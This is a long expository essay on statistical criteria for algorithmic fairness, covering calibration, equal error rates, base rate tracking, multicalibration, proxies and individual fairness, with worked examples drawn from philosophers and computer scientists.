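Room A has 12 people with coins labeled 0.75 and 8 with coins labeled 0.125. Room B has 10 people with coins labeled 0.6 and 10 with coins labeled 0.4. For simplicity, the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply.

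| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted heads, lands heads | 9 | 6 |
| Predicted heads, lands tails | 3 | 4 |
| Predicted tails, lands heads | 1 | 4 |
| Predicted tails, lands tails | 7 | 6 |
| Base rate of heads | 50% | 50% |
| Share predicted heads | 60% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
| Average score if heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
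| Average score if tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |

The predictor violates every criterion on Hedden's list of eleven except calibration. Half the people in each room get heads, so unequal base rates cannot be the reason. Yet nobody seems to have been treated unfairly because of their room. The predictor ignores rooms, the label is clearly the right thing to look at, and no other rule could be expected to predict as well. Hedden concludes that fairness does not require the other ten, which include Northpointe's own criterion, equal positive predictive value. Flores and colleagues came closer to testing what this view requires.

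One might object that predicting a coin toss can't be unfair because nothing is at stake. Hedden replies that one could attach prizes and penalties to the predictions without making them unfair to either room. He also makes the argument without coins, using any calibrated tool that predicts reoffending or default and dividing the people it scores between two rooms by lot. Some of them may have acquired their records through injustice, but the tool still does not treat anyone unfairly because of their room.

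### Clear cases and borderline cases

The predictor makes more mistakes in room B because all the coins there have close to a 0.5 chance of heads, while those in room A are more lopsided. This is an example of infra-marginality. An error rate is an average over a whole group, including people far from the threshold, so it depends on how many clear cases the group contains as well as on how the tool treats borderline ones.

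Suppose 20 more people enter room B, each with a coin that has tails on both sides. The predictor gives them all a score of 0 and is right every time. The room's false positive rate falls from 4 in 10 to 4 in 30, or 13 percent, although nobody already there gets a different score or prediction. Police could lower a group's false positive rate the same way, by arresting many of its members who pose almost no risk.

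According to Hedden, the researchers Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel think a fair tool must treat borderline cases alike, so that the least suspicious Black person it flags is exactly as suspicious as the least suspicious white person it flags. This is easy to check with labeled coins, but in real life, as Hedden admits, people disagree about which cases are borderline because they disagree about which features should count.

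Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, studied whether people make allowances for differences between groups when they judge fairness. The team recruited people with basic knowledge of machine learning, who are not typical of the public, through university mailing lists, graduate dormitories and data science groups on LinkedIn. Of the 380 people who started the survey, the team kept 85 after excluding those who did not finish, hurried or gave inconsistent answers.

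Each participant answered 28 questions about a hospital that uses AI to detect cancer in patients of "Race A" and "Race B." The questions varied the accuracy of models trained on one race alone and the amount of training data for each race. In one question, the separate models were 88 percent accurate for A and 78 percent for B, and A had three times as much training data. Participants rated the fairness of three possible final systems from 1 to 7. One was 88 percent accurate for both races, one was 83 percent accurate for both, and one kept the separate models' accuracies of 88 percent for A and 78 percent for B.

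When the separate models were equally accurate, participants preferred systems that were equally accurate for both races. When the separate models differed by ten points, the system that kept the difference had the highest average rating. It rated significantly higher than the system that gave both races the average accuracy, and usually higher than the one that raised both to the higher accuracy, though the evidence for that was weaker. But when the race with more data had the higher accuracy, the ratings of the three systems did not differ significantly. When that race had the lower accuracy, which suggests that its cancers were harder to detect, participants more clearly favored keeping the difference.

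This gives limited support to the argument from infra-marginality. Participants saw accuracy figures, not base rates or risk distributions. Anyone who prefers 88 percent accuracy for one race and 78 percent for the other over 88 percent for both accepts worse cancer detection for one race with no gain to the other. Tong and colleagues suggest people anchored on the original figures. Some may also have doubted that the hospital could achieve 88 percent for both.

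### Comparing group averages

The philosopher Benjamin Eva also wants scores to reflect real differences in risk, but he compares whole groups. His criterion, base rate tracking, requires the difference between two groups' average scores to equal the difference between their base rates. *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition* (Eva 2024) presents this as a group version of the principle that similar people should receive similar scores. Groups can be compared by their base rates, but applying the principle to individuals requires measuring how similar two people are, and Eva doubts that there is a principled way to do so.

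The scores in the two-group example pass, since they average 0.5 in A and 0.3 in B. Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024) proved in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* that every score calibrated within groups passes. A score can also pass without being calibrated, for example if it overstates everyone's risk by the same amount.

Base rate tracking can catch a fault that the weaker version of calibration misses. Suppose the tool in the two-group example reported 0.9 instead of 0.7. People with that score would still have the outcome equally often in both groups, so the weaker version would hold. But the average scores would be 0.62 and 0.34, which differ by 28 points, while the base rates differ by only 20. *Reevaluating COMPAS* notes that COMPAS satisfies the weaker version, a condition Eva considers insufficient for fairness.

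Base rate tracking does not escape the conflict with balanced errors. Let p be a group's base rate, x the average score of its members without the outcome, and y the average score of those with it. The average score minus the base rate is then

(1 − p)x + py − p = x − p(1 + x − y).

Tracking requires this quantity to be the same in both groups, and balance requires x and y to be the same. If the base rates differ, both requirements can hold only if 1 + x − y is zero, which means that y is 1 and x is 0, so prediction must again be perfect. Stewart and colleagues show that the result also holds if one compares ratios instead of differences.

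Averages can also hide unfairness inside a group. Hu discusses Eva's hypothetical tool, which scores drivers only by their credit record. Young drivers have a risk of 3.75 percent whatever their credit, while older drivers have a risk of 2.5 percent with good credit and 5 percent with bad. The tool scores drivers with good credit at 5 percent and those with bad credit at 10 percent. If the four kinds of driver are equally common, both age groups have the same average score and the same base rate, so base rate tracking holds.

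Calibration fails because older drivers are safer than young ones at the lower score and more dangerous at the higher one. Eva considers the tool fair to both age groups because the differences offset each other. Hu answers that the offset is little consolation to an older driver with good credit, and that it is unfair to sort young drivers by a credit record that does not predict their accidents.

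Eva's criterion also requires that real differences in base rates show up in the scores. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a reason to doubt that fairness always requires this. Airports screen everyone's bags even though some passengers are more likely to carry forbidden items, and people see this equal treatment as fair.

### Groups that no lottery created

Hedden acknowledges that race and gender, unlike the randomly filled rooms in his example, influence how people behave and what features they have, and are bases of historical oppression. Error rates can differ so much between his rooms only because each holds 20 people. If thousands were randomly assigned to each room, the error rates would be nearly equal. A large gap between large groups therefore suggests that something other than chance distributed the features on which the tool relies. Courts also lack the labels available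 in his example and have only answers to questions that a designer chose.

A weaker version of the argument still holds. A single case in which it is fair to violate a criterion shows that fairness does not always require that criterion. But fairness might still require it in particular cases, such as between groups shaped by past injustice.

Hedden would say that in those cases the unfairness lies in society, or in how people use the predictions, and that we should look for the remedy there. He draws a comparison with a city's rush-hour charge on drivers, meant to reduce traffic. The charge takes a larger share of poor drivers' income, but the city can cut their income tax instead of dropping the charge or adding exemptions. Hedden accepts that such remedies are often unavailable. A company that sells risk scores cannot change the tax code, so there may be good reason to modify or abandon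 even a fair algorithm.

### Which groups should count

Hu raises a problem that would remain in a just society. Everyone belongs to many groups, and a score can be calibrated for some of those groups but not others. In her example, a score of 8 is supposed to mean an 80 percent chance of the outcome. The table gives the actual rate among people with that score in each of eight groups of equal size.

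| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Black, age 35 | 80% | 80% |
| Black, age 20 | 100% | 60% |
| White, age 35 | 100% | 60% |
| White, age 20 | 90% | 70% |

The score is calibrated by race, by age, and even by race and age together, since every row averages 80 percent. But the outcome rate is 92.5 percent for men and 67.5 percent for women. Consider Emily, a white woman of 20 with a score of 8. Her chance of the outcome is 80 percent based on her race or her age, 67.5 percent based on her sex, and 70 percent based on all three. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hu argues that we can use calibration by race to interpret Emily's score only if race is the right group for judging her risk, which defenders of calibration assume without argument. And if they had a general method for finding the right group, they could look up that group's outcome rate and would not need calibration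 to interpret her score.

A defender of calibration can make a more modest claim, that once a judge knows the score, learning the person's race should not change the estimate of risk. In Hu's example, this holds for race but not for sex. People can test the claim, as Flores and colleagues did for race and COMPAS scores, but it does not settle Emily's own risk. Hu calls such group-level assurances "cold comfort" to the person who gets the score, though she allows that calibration may have some other justification.

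Calibration for every possible group is too strict a requirement. Stewart (2022) proves in *Identity and the Limits of Fair Assessment* that only a perfect predictor can meet it. A group can consist of one person, and the only calibrated score for that person is 1 if they have the outcome and 0 if they don't. Allowing small differences hardly helps, because a tool that is within five points of calibration for every group must give each person a score within five points of their actual outcome.

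A score can be calibrated by race and by sex without being calibrated for their intersections. In one of Stewart's examples, six people receive a score of 2/3. The outcome occurs for two thirds of the men, and likewise for two thirds of the women, of the Black people and of the white people. But it occurs for the one Black woman and the one white man, and for only one of the two Black men and one of the two white women. The score therefore understates the Black woman's risk, even though it is calibrated for women and for Black people.

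Stewart relates this to *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors*, in which five Black women sued over layoffs based on seniority. The company had hired no Black women before 1964, so the plaintiffs had less seniority to protect them. The court would hear a claim of race discrimination or of sex discrimination, "but not a combination of both." It saw no sex discrimination because the company had hired women before 1964. Stewart also proves that a score calibrated for every intersection is calibrated for the broader groups, which is a reason to test the intersections directly.

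Multicalibration is a technical response to these objections. A designer lists many groups, which may overlap, and checks the scores in each. If the outcome rate among a group's members with a given score differs from that score by more than a set tolerance, the designer adjusts their scores and checks again. Each adjustment reduces the average squared error, so the process eventually stops. In Hu's example, adding sex to the list would move the men's score to 0.925 and the women's to 0.675. Emily's score would then be close to the 70 percent rate of her narrowest group. But a Black woman of 35, whose group has a rate of 80 percent, would now have a score 12.5 percentage points too low unless the list included that group.

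Hu accepts that multicalibration can make predictions more accurate but denies that it makes scores mean the same for everyone, because an imperfect tool always leaves some group miscalibrated. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) points out that multicalibration does not determine a unique set of predictions, so two models can both pass and still give the same person different scores. Its partial remedy is to treat the people on whom the models disagree as another group, since at least one model must be wrong about that group. Adding such groups to the list removes the disagreements.

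A more practical limit is the amount of data available. Dividing Broward County's 7,214 defendants by two sexes, five racial categories, six age bands and ten scores would leave an average of 12 people in each cell, too few to distinguish miscalibration from chance.

### Calibrated but poorly informed

A score can be calibrated and still provide very little information about individuals. As Stewart notes, a tool that gives everyone their group's base rate is calibrated within groups. In the two-group example, everyone in A would score 0.5 and everyone in B would score 0.3. A court with a threshold of 0.4 would then detain everyone in A and release everyone in B. Each score would be accurate but limited evidence, and the 500 members of A without the outcome would have a strong complaint about being detained.

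Sometimes group membership is the only information available. Hedden imagines two rooms of unlabeled coins, where every coin in room A has a 0.1 chance of heads and every coin in room B has a 0.3 chance. A calibrated score for these coins must depend on the room. If fairness cannot require both calibration and blindness to group membership, he is inclined to drop the second requirement.

A score that ignores available information about only one group is harder to excuse. Suppose the outcome in the two-group example is a missed loan payment, and a lender approves anyone with a score below 0.25. If the lender used everything in its files, it would approve 400 members of A and 800 members of B, all with a score of 0.2. If it used the files for A but gave everyone in B a score of 0.3, it would still approve 400 members of A but nobody in B. The scores would be calibrated in both groups and the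 same threshold would apply to everyone, but the lender would reject 800 members of B who have the same risk as the members of A it approves.

The same trick works in Hedden's example of the coins and rooms. A predictor that read the labels in room A and gave everyone in room B a score of 0.5 would be calibrated in both rooms. Hedden's predictor seems fair partly because it reads every label, which calibration does not require. Defenders of this view therefore need to add that a tool must make comparable use of the available information about every group. An auditor who sees only scores and outcomes cannot check this. In the loan example, the mean squared error in B rises from 0.17 to 0.21 when the lender ignores its files, but the auditor would also need the files to discover that.

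## The view that mistakes must fall equally on groups

An auditor with only scores and outcomes can still count the mistakes in each group. In the two-group example, the tool wrongly flags 180 people in A (36 percent of those without the outcome) and 60 in B (8.6 percent). Suppose a flag means jail until trial. One of the 180 could complain that harmless people in A go to jail about four times as often as harmless people in B. A court could reply that a flag is right 70 percent of the time in both groups. This would explain why the court relies on flags, but the complaint is about how wrongful jailing is divided between the groups.

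Several writers start from this complaint, and Hellman argues for it in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*. She thinks fairness is mostly about how we treat people, and that what we should do depends on how much harm a mistake would do as well as on what we should believe. A doctor may recommend rabies shots for a baby after a bat gets into the house, even if it probably did not bite her, because untreated rabies is fatal. A juror who is 75 percent sure that a man threw a punch should acquit him in a criminal trial but find him liable in a civil one. Equal predictive accuracy helps a court decide what to believe, so Hellman considers it a poor measure of fair treatment.

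These examples do not by themselves support equal error rates across groups. The juror combines a degree of belief with a standard of proof that reflects how bad each kind of mistake would be, and a court can do the same with a calibrated score and a suitable threshold.

### Equal opportunity and its price

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) argue in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* that the burden of imperfect prediction should fall on the decision-maker, who can improve the predictions, rather than on the people whose outcomes the tool predicts badly.

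"Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" proposed equalized odds and a weaker criterion, equal opportunity, which protects only people who would turn out to deserve the benefit. Among people who would repay a loan, the same share of each group must get one, but approval rates among people who would default may differ between groups. If the lender flags people it expects to default and refuses them loans, equal opportunity means equal false positive rates. Unlike statistical parity, both criteria allow perfect prediction.

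Their method, called post-processing, changes how the user acts on the model's scores but not the trained model itself. Each possible rule is a point on a graph, with the false positive rate on one axis and the share of people with the outcome who get a flag on the other. Raising or lowering a group's threshold moves its point along a curve, and choosing at random between two thresholds can reach any point on the straight line between their points. Each group therefore has a region of reachable points. Any point in both regions gives equalized odds, and the designer picks the one with the lowest expected loss. Equal opportunity requires matching only one error rate, so a separate threshold for each group is enough when the scores are fine-grained. The tool in the two-group example has only two scores, so its user has to make some decisions at random unless they flag everyone or nobody.

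| | False positive rate, A | False positive rate, B | False negative rate, A | False negative rate, B | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original flags | 36% | 8.6% | 16% | 53.3% | 480 |
| A's false positive rate cut to B's | 8.6% | 8.6% | 80% | 53.3% | 663 |
| B's false positive rate raised to A's | 36% | 36% | 16% | 37.3% | 624 |
| Equalized odds | 23.8% | 23.8% | 44.4% | 44.4% | 641 |

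To cut A's false positive rate, the user flags only 143 (23.8 percent) of the 600 members of A who score 0.7, chosen at random. This spares 137 people a wrong flag but misses 320 more people who have the outcome. To raise B's rate instead, the user keeps B's 200 flags and also flags 240 people chosen at random from the 800 who score 0.2. Of those 240, 48 have the outcome and 192 do not. Reich and Vijaykumar's method produces the same equalized odds solution.

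If a wrong flag and a missed outcome are equally bad, raising B's rate equalizes false positive rates with the least total harm from errors. The court would jail 192 more harmless people in B, and nobody in A would be better off. Philosophers call this leveling down, because it achieves equality only by making some people worse off. (Cutting A's rate results in less total harm once a wrong flag is more than about 1.12 times as bad as a missed outcome.) In *Algorithmic Indirect Discrimination, Fairness and Harm*, Thomsen argues that objections of this type defeat criteria that require equal shares of flags, equal accuracy or an equal mix of errors. On his account, when a neutral rule that disadvantages one group is morally bad, it is bad because it causes harm.

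A defender of equal error rates can consistently say that leveling down is worse overall but fairer in one respect. However, this makes equality a consideration that other values can easily outweigh. Hardt and colleagues argue more practically that a lender that must equalize error rates loses money as long as its predictions for some group are poor, so it has a reason to collect better data.

They estimated the loss with 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, for a lender that profits from a loan if the borrower's chance of defaulting is below 18 percent. With the same threshold for everyone, Black people who would not have defaulted were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian people who would not have. The single threshold earned 99.3 percent of the maximum profit, compared with 92.8 percent under equal opportunity, 80.2 percent under equalized odds and 69.8 percent under statistical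 parity. Equalized odds reduced profit so much because the lender had to be as imprecise with every group as with the one whose defaults the score predicted least accurately.

The argument from incentives is convincing for a lender, which loses money on its own mistakes, but less so for a court. A court's wrong flags harm defendants and its missed ones harm future victims, so it could equalize its error rates without much pressure to predict better.

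*Does the End Justify the Means?* (2022) treats the method's two devices, group thresholds and randomization, as separate moral issues. They raise different complaints because group thresholds treat people with the same score differently depending on their group, while randomization does so within one group. Of the members of A with a score of 0.7, 143 would go to jail while 457 would go home.

### Unfairness itself, or a sign of it

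A regulator that required equalized odds would be treating unequal error rates as unfair in themselves. Hardt and colleagues regard a violation only as a reason to investigate, and they proved a result that shows why.

Suppose a lender's best predictor in one town combines an applicant's financial history with the language the applicant speaks at home, which reveals ethnicity. In another town, the best predictor is income alone, which affects repayment directly but differs between ethnic groups. Only the first lender seems to be profiling people, yet the two towns can have the same statistics for scores, groups and outcomes. Both scores then fail equalized odds but satisfy calibration, since a given score means the same chance of repayment in every group. No test that uses only these statistics can tell the lenders apart.

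Hellman also treats inequality as a sign, but she looks at the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate. One can state a decision rule as a required level of confidence or as an acceptable balance of mistakes. The English jurist William Blackstone stated a balance when he wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If juries needed proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict white defendants but only a balance of probabilities to convict Black ones, everyone would call it disparate treatment. Hellman argues that applying a different balance of mistakes to each race would be disparate treatment too.

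For COMPAS, her ratio is about 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants. In the two-group example, it is 2.25 in A and 0.16 in B, or 2.25 and 0.375 if calculated from numbers of people instead of rates. These ratios look like those of a court that worries more about missing dangerous people in A and more about jailing harmless people in B.

But the ratio can differ without any difference in treatment. In the two-group example, it differs only because more members of A score 0.7, which is also why the base rates differ. Hellman accepts this, noting that if the police arrested the first 100 people they met on the street, one would hope to see far more people go free for each conviction than if they had arrested only strong suspects. She concludes that unequal ratios suggest unfairness but do not constitute it. Officials who find them have a reason to spend money on checking whether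 the data are accurate, for instance whether arrests reflect policing more than crime, and to ask whether past injustice produced the difference in base rates.

Babic and Johnson King (2023) argue in *Algorithmic fairness and resentment* that fairness depends on how much a decision-maker cares about people in one group relative to people in another, not on the outcomes for each group. This relative concern affects how much evidence the decision-maker requires. A court that cared less about wrongly jailing members of group A would settle for weaker evidence against them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Babic and Johnson King treat an unequal ratio of false positives to false negatives as prima facie evidence of unequal care.

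This evidence can mislead in both directions. Nobody in the two-group example scores between 0.2 and 0.7, so a court with a threshold of 0.5 for everyone would flag the same people as a court with thresholds of 0.3 for A and 0.6 for B. The second court needs less evidence to jail members of A than members of B, but an auditor could not learn this from the error rates and would have to find out how the court chose its thresholds.

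Will Fleisher's *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence* (PhilArchive) treats statistical fairness criteria in general as evidence of bias. He thinks the main problems with these criteria come from misunderstanding what they are. People use them both to check systems for bias and to constrain how models are trained. If a criterion is only evidence of bias, using it to constrain training is risky, because a designer can remove the evidence and leave its cause in place, for example by adding 240 random flags in B.

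The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two other views that are more specific about the underlying problem. One is Grant's, which calls the problem evidentiary unfairness. Disadvantaged people often have fewer of the features that predict good outcomes, so a poor person who would repay a loan has trouble showing it. The 180 wrongly flagged members of A are in this position if their files look the same as those of the 420 whom the tool flags correctly. The natural reading is that the unfairness is the lack of evidence that could set them apart, and that a high false positive rate is a symptom. A lottery among the 600 would lower that rate, but it would not help the harmless people among them show that they are harmless.

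Lazar and Stone come closest to treating unequal performance as unfair in itself, but with conditions. They consider a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group than for an advantaged one and its designer could improve it for the disadvantaged group without unreasonably compromising predictions for the advantaged group. They also think that anyone who endorses such a model reinforces unjust structures. Their conditions don't support leveling down, because making predictions worse for the advantaged group would not improve them for the disadvantaged one. Lazar and Stone would also condemn the lender whose scores were calibrated although it ignored one group's files, if that group were disadvantaged.

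Lazar and Stone hold that a history of injustice can give us reasons to care about unequal performance that do not apply in every logically possible world. Hedden's example of the coins and rooms has no such history, so it is not a counterexample to their view. However, their criterion differs from equal error rates. In the two-group example, the tool classifies 74 percent of A and 78 percent of B correctly, although one group's false positive rate is four times the other's. Someone in A who was wrongly flagged might find that the criterion misses most of their complaint.

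### Whether the other group would have been safer

Infra-marginality is a problem for this view too. If the police arrested 500 more members of A who posed almost no risk, A's false positive rate would fall by half, to 18 percent, but the tool would still wrongly flag the same 180 people. This suggests that the rate does not measure what the tool did to any of them.

Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, turns this into an argument against equal false positive rates. A teacher grades two sections of a course. Section 1 has 20 papers that deserve an A and 10 that deserve a B, and Section 2 has the reverse. The teacher gives 10 Bs in Section 1 and 20 in Section 2, and 80 percent of the Bs in each section are correct. The wrong Bs go to 2 of the 20 students who deserved an A in Section 1 and 4 of the 10 who deserved one in Section 2. Filbert, one of those four, complains that being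 in Section 2 made him four times as likely to get the wrong grade.

Long answers that Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in Section 1, because the teacher would have graded his paper the same way there. If the teacher had graded Section 1 a little more harshly, giving 12 Bs of which three were wrong, Filbert should prefer Section 2, even though its false positive rate would still be 40 percent, compared with 15 percent in Section 1. Long concludes that a higher false positive rate gives people no complaint of procedural unfairness if it gives them no reason to prefer another group.

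The argument depends on Filbert's paper staying the same when he changes sections. That is reasonable, because his section does not affect how well he writes. But race and class affect what ends up in a person's file. A man who grew up poor and would repay a loan might well have had a better credit record if he had grown up rich, so he has a reason to wish he had belonged to the other group. Grant's account explains what he lacks. Long could reply that this shows an injustice in how people acquire their records, and that the lender still treats equal records equally. Long's argument shows that the lender does not treat the man worse because of his group, but the man is still at a disadvantage.

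Equal error rates may appeal to people partly because of cases that require no prediction. Long imagines 50 men and 100 women who are all short enough for a caving trip that has room for only 120 people. A fair lottery would give everyone the same one-in-five chance of missing out, whatever their sex. But a court cannot hold a lottery among harmless defendants, because it does not know which defendants are harmless. Clinton Castro and Michele Loi raise a related objection in a 2023 reply to Sune Holm, who had based equal performance across groups on the philosopher John Broome's principle of fairness. They argue that the principle requires equal chances for actual individuals, which equal group rates do not provide.

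### An ordinary hiring committee

In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen uses Long's argument to object to calibration. He imagines 500 men and 500 women who apply for a type of job. Because past sexism kept women from gaining experience, 180 of the men and only 20 of the women are qualified. A committee reads the applications without regard to sex and correctly judges 90 percent of the qualified applicants and 90 percent of the unqualified ones.

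| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified, judged qualified | 162 | 18 |
| Qualified, judged unqualified | 18 | 2 |
| Unqualified, judged qualified | 32 | 48 |
| Unqualified, judged unqualified | 288 | 432 |
| Share of unqualified people judged qualified | 10% | 10% |
| Share of qualified people judged unqualified | 10% | 10% |
| Share of people judged qualified who are qualified | 84% | 27% |

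The committee's error rates are equal for men and women, but its verdict "qualified" is far more reliable for men. Researchers often test for hiring bias by sending employers identical applications under male and female names. This committee would pass such a test, and most people would call it unbiased. To make its verdicts equally reliable, it would have to favor men, for instance by giving them extra points. It seems odd that men could call the committee unfair for giving them no extra points, or too few.

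By Long's own reasoning, an unqualified man whom the committee rejects has no complaint, even though a greater share of the women it approves are unqualified. If he had been a woman, his chance of being mistakenly approved would still have been 10 percent.

Lippert-Rasmussen also asks whether calibration might matter for courts or algorithms in a way it doesn't for hiring committees. If a computer made the same decision as the committee about every applicant, it is hard to see how only one of them could be unfair. He also thinks it makes no difference whether the employer is private or the state. He therefore rejects the claim that fairness requires calibration when base rates differ, though he admits that his case for treating courts and hiring alike is inconclusive.

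The example weakens the calibration view more than it supports equal error rates. The name test shows only that the committee treats identical applications identically. A tool like COMPAS, which does not use race, would pass a similar test because changing only a defendant's race would not change the score, yet its error rates are unequal. Lippert-Rasmussen concludes that neither criterion is necessary for fairness. He would allow adjustments to equalize error rates in principle, but he does not argue that courts should make them. In *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), he adds that perhaps neither criterion defines algorithmic fairness.

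A defender of calibration can also question whether the committee's verdicts are scores, since "qualified" is a judgment about an applicant rather than an estimate of probability. If the committee told an employer that everyone it approved had a 69 percent chance of being qualified, the rate for men and women combined, it would mislead the employer about both.

### Detention, help and the cost of a mistake

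Long does allow a court to use different thresholds if mistakes harm one group more. He thinks there are many reasons to believe that jail before trial does more harm to Black defendants and their communities. Under the earlier bail formula, a/(a + b), group A's threshold is 0.5 if a wrongful detention is as bad as a wrongful release, and it rises to 0.67 if a wrongful detention in that group is twice as bad.

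This would make the error rates equal only by luck. In the two-group example, a threshold of 0.67 changes nothing, because A's high scorers are at 0.7. Once a wrongful detention in A is more than 7/3 times as bad as a wrongful release, the threshold passes 0.7 and the court releases everyone in A. A's false positive rate therefore drops from 36 percent to zero without ever equaling B's 8.6 percent. The harm of detention justifies the change, and would justify it even if the two groups had identical base rates.

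False positive rates can still affect that harm. Long notes that jailing a large share of a community's harmless people may do damage that grows with the share, such as by breaking up families that depend on one another. Outsiders may also draw hostile conclusions about a group from the number of its members in jail. Both effects would make each further wrongful detention worse in A than in B and could support a higher threshold for A. A higher threshold would give people wrongly flagged in A much of what equal error rates were meant to provide, but how much higher it should be depends on evidence about harm, which scores and outcomes do not provide.

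The same errors harm different people when a flag brings help. Long imagines officials who give money to people at high risk of re-arrest. Equal false positive rates would then require a higher threshold for Black defendants, so some of them would get nothing while white defendants with the same risk were paid. In the two-group example, suppose a flag brings a place in a support program. The 180 people wrongly flagged in A get help they did not need, which wastes money but does them little harm. The people with a complaint are those who needed help and did not get it, and they make up 53.3 percent of people with the outcome in B and 16 percent in A. Lowering A's false positive rate to match B's would take places from 457 members of A, 320 of whom needed them.

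Lippert-Rasmussen doubts that the difference between harm and benefit matters, since one can describe avoiding jail as a benefit. But that description does not change which mistake hurts the person being judged. Equal opportunity accounts for this by protecting the people who merit the benefit, whatever it is. For bail, it requires equal false positive rates, and for the support program, equal false negative rates. The program could meet this requirement by adding 560 places for low scorers in B, 448 of which would go to people who did not need them. That is expensive, but a wasted place does far less damage than a wrongful night in jail. Mayson, a law professor, argues that the criminal justice system should respond to risk with support rather than restraint whenever it can.

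## The view that group membership must make no difference to the decision

On this view, a decision is fair if membership in a protected group makes no difference to it. Someone in group A whom the tool wrongly flags may not care how often it errs in each group and may object simply that they would have gone free if they had belonged to group B. Orchestras apply a similar idea when they audition musicians behind a screen, since a jury cannot penalize a trait it does not know about. But "no difference" is hard to define when so much else about people depends on their group.

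### Deleting the column

The simplest approach is to remove the protected characteristic from the data, which researchers call fairness through unawareness. COMPAS meets this standard for race. But a learning algorithm can often infer the removed characteristic from other columns. If 90 percent of the people in one ZIP code are Black and 90 percent of those in another, equally large one are white, a lender who knows an applicant's ZIP code can guess their race correctly nine times in ten. This can affect decisions without anyone intending it, because the algorithm uses whatever predicts repayment, and if race predicts it, variables that closely track race will too.

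Deleting the column for group membership can also hurt the people it should protect. Women tend to reoffend less than men with similar records. Suppose 800 men and 200 women have identical files, and 50 percent of the men and 30 percent of the women go on to reoffend. A tool that ignores sex has to give all 1,000 the same score, and the most accurate one is 0.46, the overall rate. A court with a threshold of 0.4 would then jail all 200 women, although their rate of 30 percent is below the threshold. Because the files are identical, the score can be calibrated for both sexes only if it uses sex. The court would then release the women and jail the men, and a man could object that he would be free if he were a woman. A defender of blindness accepts that objection, but Hedden, who thinks fairness may require calibration, would side with the women.

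### When a ZIP code stands in for race

If a lender may not use race, whether it may use ZIP codes depends on what makes a variable a proxy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several competing accounts.

On one account, a variable is a proxy for a protected characteristic if the two are strongly correlated. ZIP code is then a proxy for race in a segregated city but not in a mixed one. This definition leaves open how strong the correlation has to be, and in which direction. A hiring tool might mark down graduates of five women's colleges. Nearly all of these graduates are women, but most women studied elsewhere. The US Supreme Court faced a similar asymmetry in *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), which concerned a preference for veterans in state jobs. Almost all veterans were men, but the court declined to treat veteran status as a proxy for sex, partly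 because the non-veterans included both men and women. The definition also covers variables that matter for their own sake, so a fire department's strength test would be a proxy for sex.

On a narrower account, a variable is a proxy if it predicts the outcome only because it correlates with the protected characteristic. This account passes the strength test. It rules out the hiring tool if attending those colleges predicts poor results only because the graduates are women. The account is appealing because a ban on using sex would achieve little if employers could use a variable whose whole predictive value came from sex. But ZIP code, the most familiar example of a proxy, is not a proxy for race on this account, because it also predicts repayment by reflecting wealth and income.

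On another account, whether a variable is a proxy depends on why it correlates with group membership. ZIP code is a proxy for race if past housing discrimination helps explain where people of different races live. This is the expected result for ZIP codes, but income and wealth would also be proxies, since past discrimination helps explain racial differences in both, and a lender can hardly ignore them. If two groups came to live in different places without any injustice, ZIP code would not be a proxy even if it revealed group membership perfectly.

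The last account defines a proxy by the decision-maker's intention, which also mattered in *Feeney*, where the court found no evidence that the legislature meant to exclude women. A lender that chose ZIP codes to avoid Black borrowers would be using a proxy, but a lender whose software found the same pattern unprompted would not, even though both would refuse the same applicants.

### Similar people, similar decisions

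A regulator can put a condition on the decisions instead of sorting variables into permitted and forbidden ones. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) proposed one such condition in *Fairness Through Awareness*. Their example was an advertising network that used people's browsing and shopping to place them in one of 66 market segments. The bank Capital One then used these segments to choose which credit card to show each person. Such a system could steer minorities toward worse cards even if its data didn't include race.

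Their criterion, individual fairness, is a precise version of "treat like cases alike." For any two people x and y,

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y).

M(x) is the set of probabilities that the rule gives person x each possible outcome. D measures how far apart two such sets are. For a yes-or-no decision, it can be the difference between the two people's chances of a yes. The distance d(x, y) measures how different x and y are for the purpose of the decision.

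In the two-group example, let d be the difference in score. People scored 0.7 and 0.2 are then 0.5 apart, so their chances of being flagged may differ by at most 50 percentage points. The original rule fails because it flags everyone with the higher score and nobody with the lower one. Flagging a random 70 percent of the high scorers and 20 percent of the low scorers would pass. With fine-grained scores, every sharp threshold fails under this measure, because people just above and just below it have nearly the same score but get opposite results.

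The condition also limits how differently a rule can treat groups. Dwork and colleagues proved that it guarantees near statistical parity exactly when the groups are close in "earthmover distance," the smallest average distance that members of one group would have to move for the group to match the other. Here, 40 percent of group A would have to move from 0.7 to 0.2, which gives a distance of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The shares flagged can therefore differ by at most 20 percentage points, half the gap under the original rule.

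All of this depends on the measure of similarity, and choosing one requires a moral judgment. Suppose one college applicant has a test score of 1,200 and another, from a disadvantaged group, has 1,100. If the measure compares raw scores, the college may favor the first applicant. If it adds 100 points to the second applicant's score, much as some admissions offices do, the two count as identical and must have the same chance of admission. A measure that put everyone in group A far from everyone in group B would allow open discrimination.

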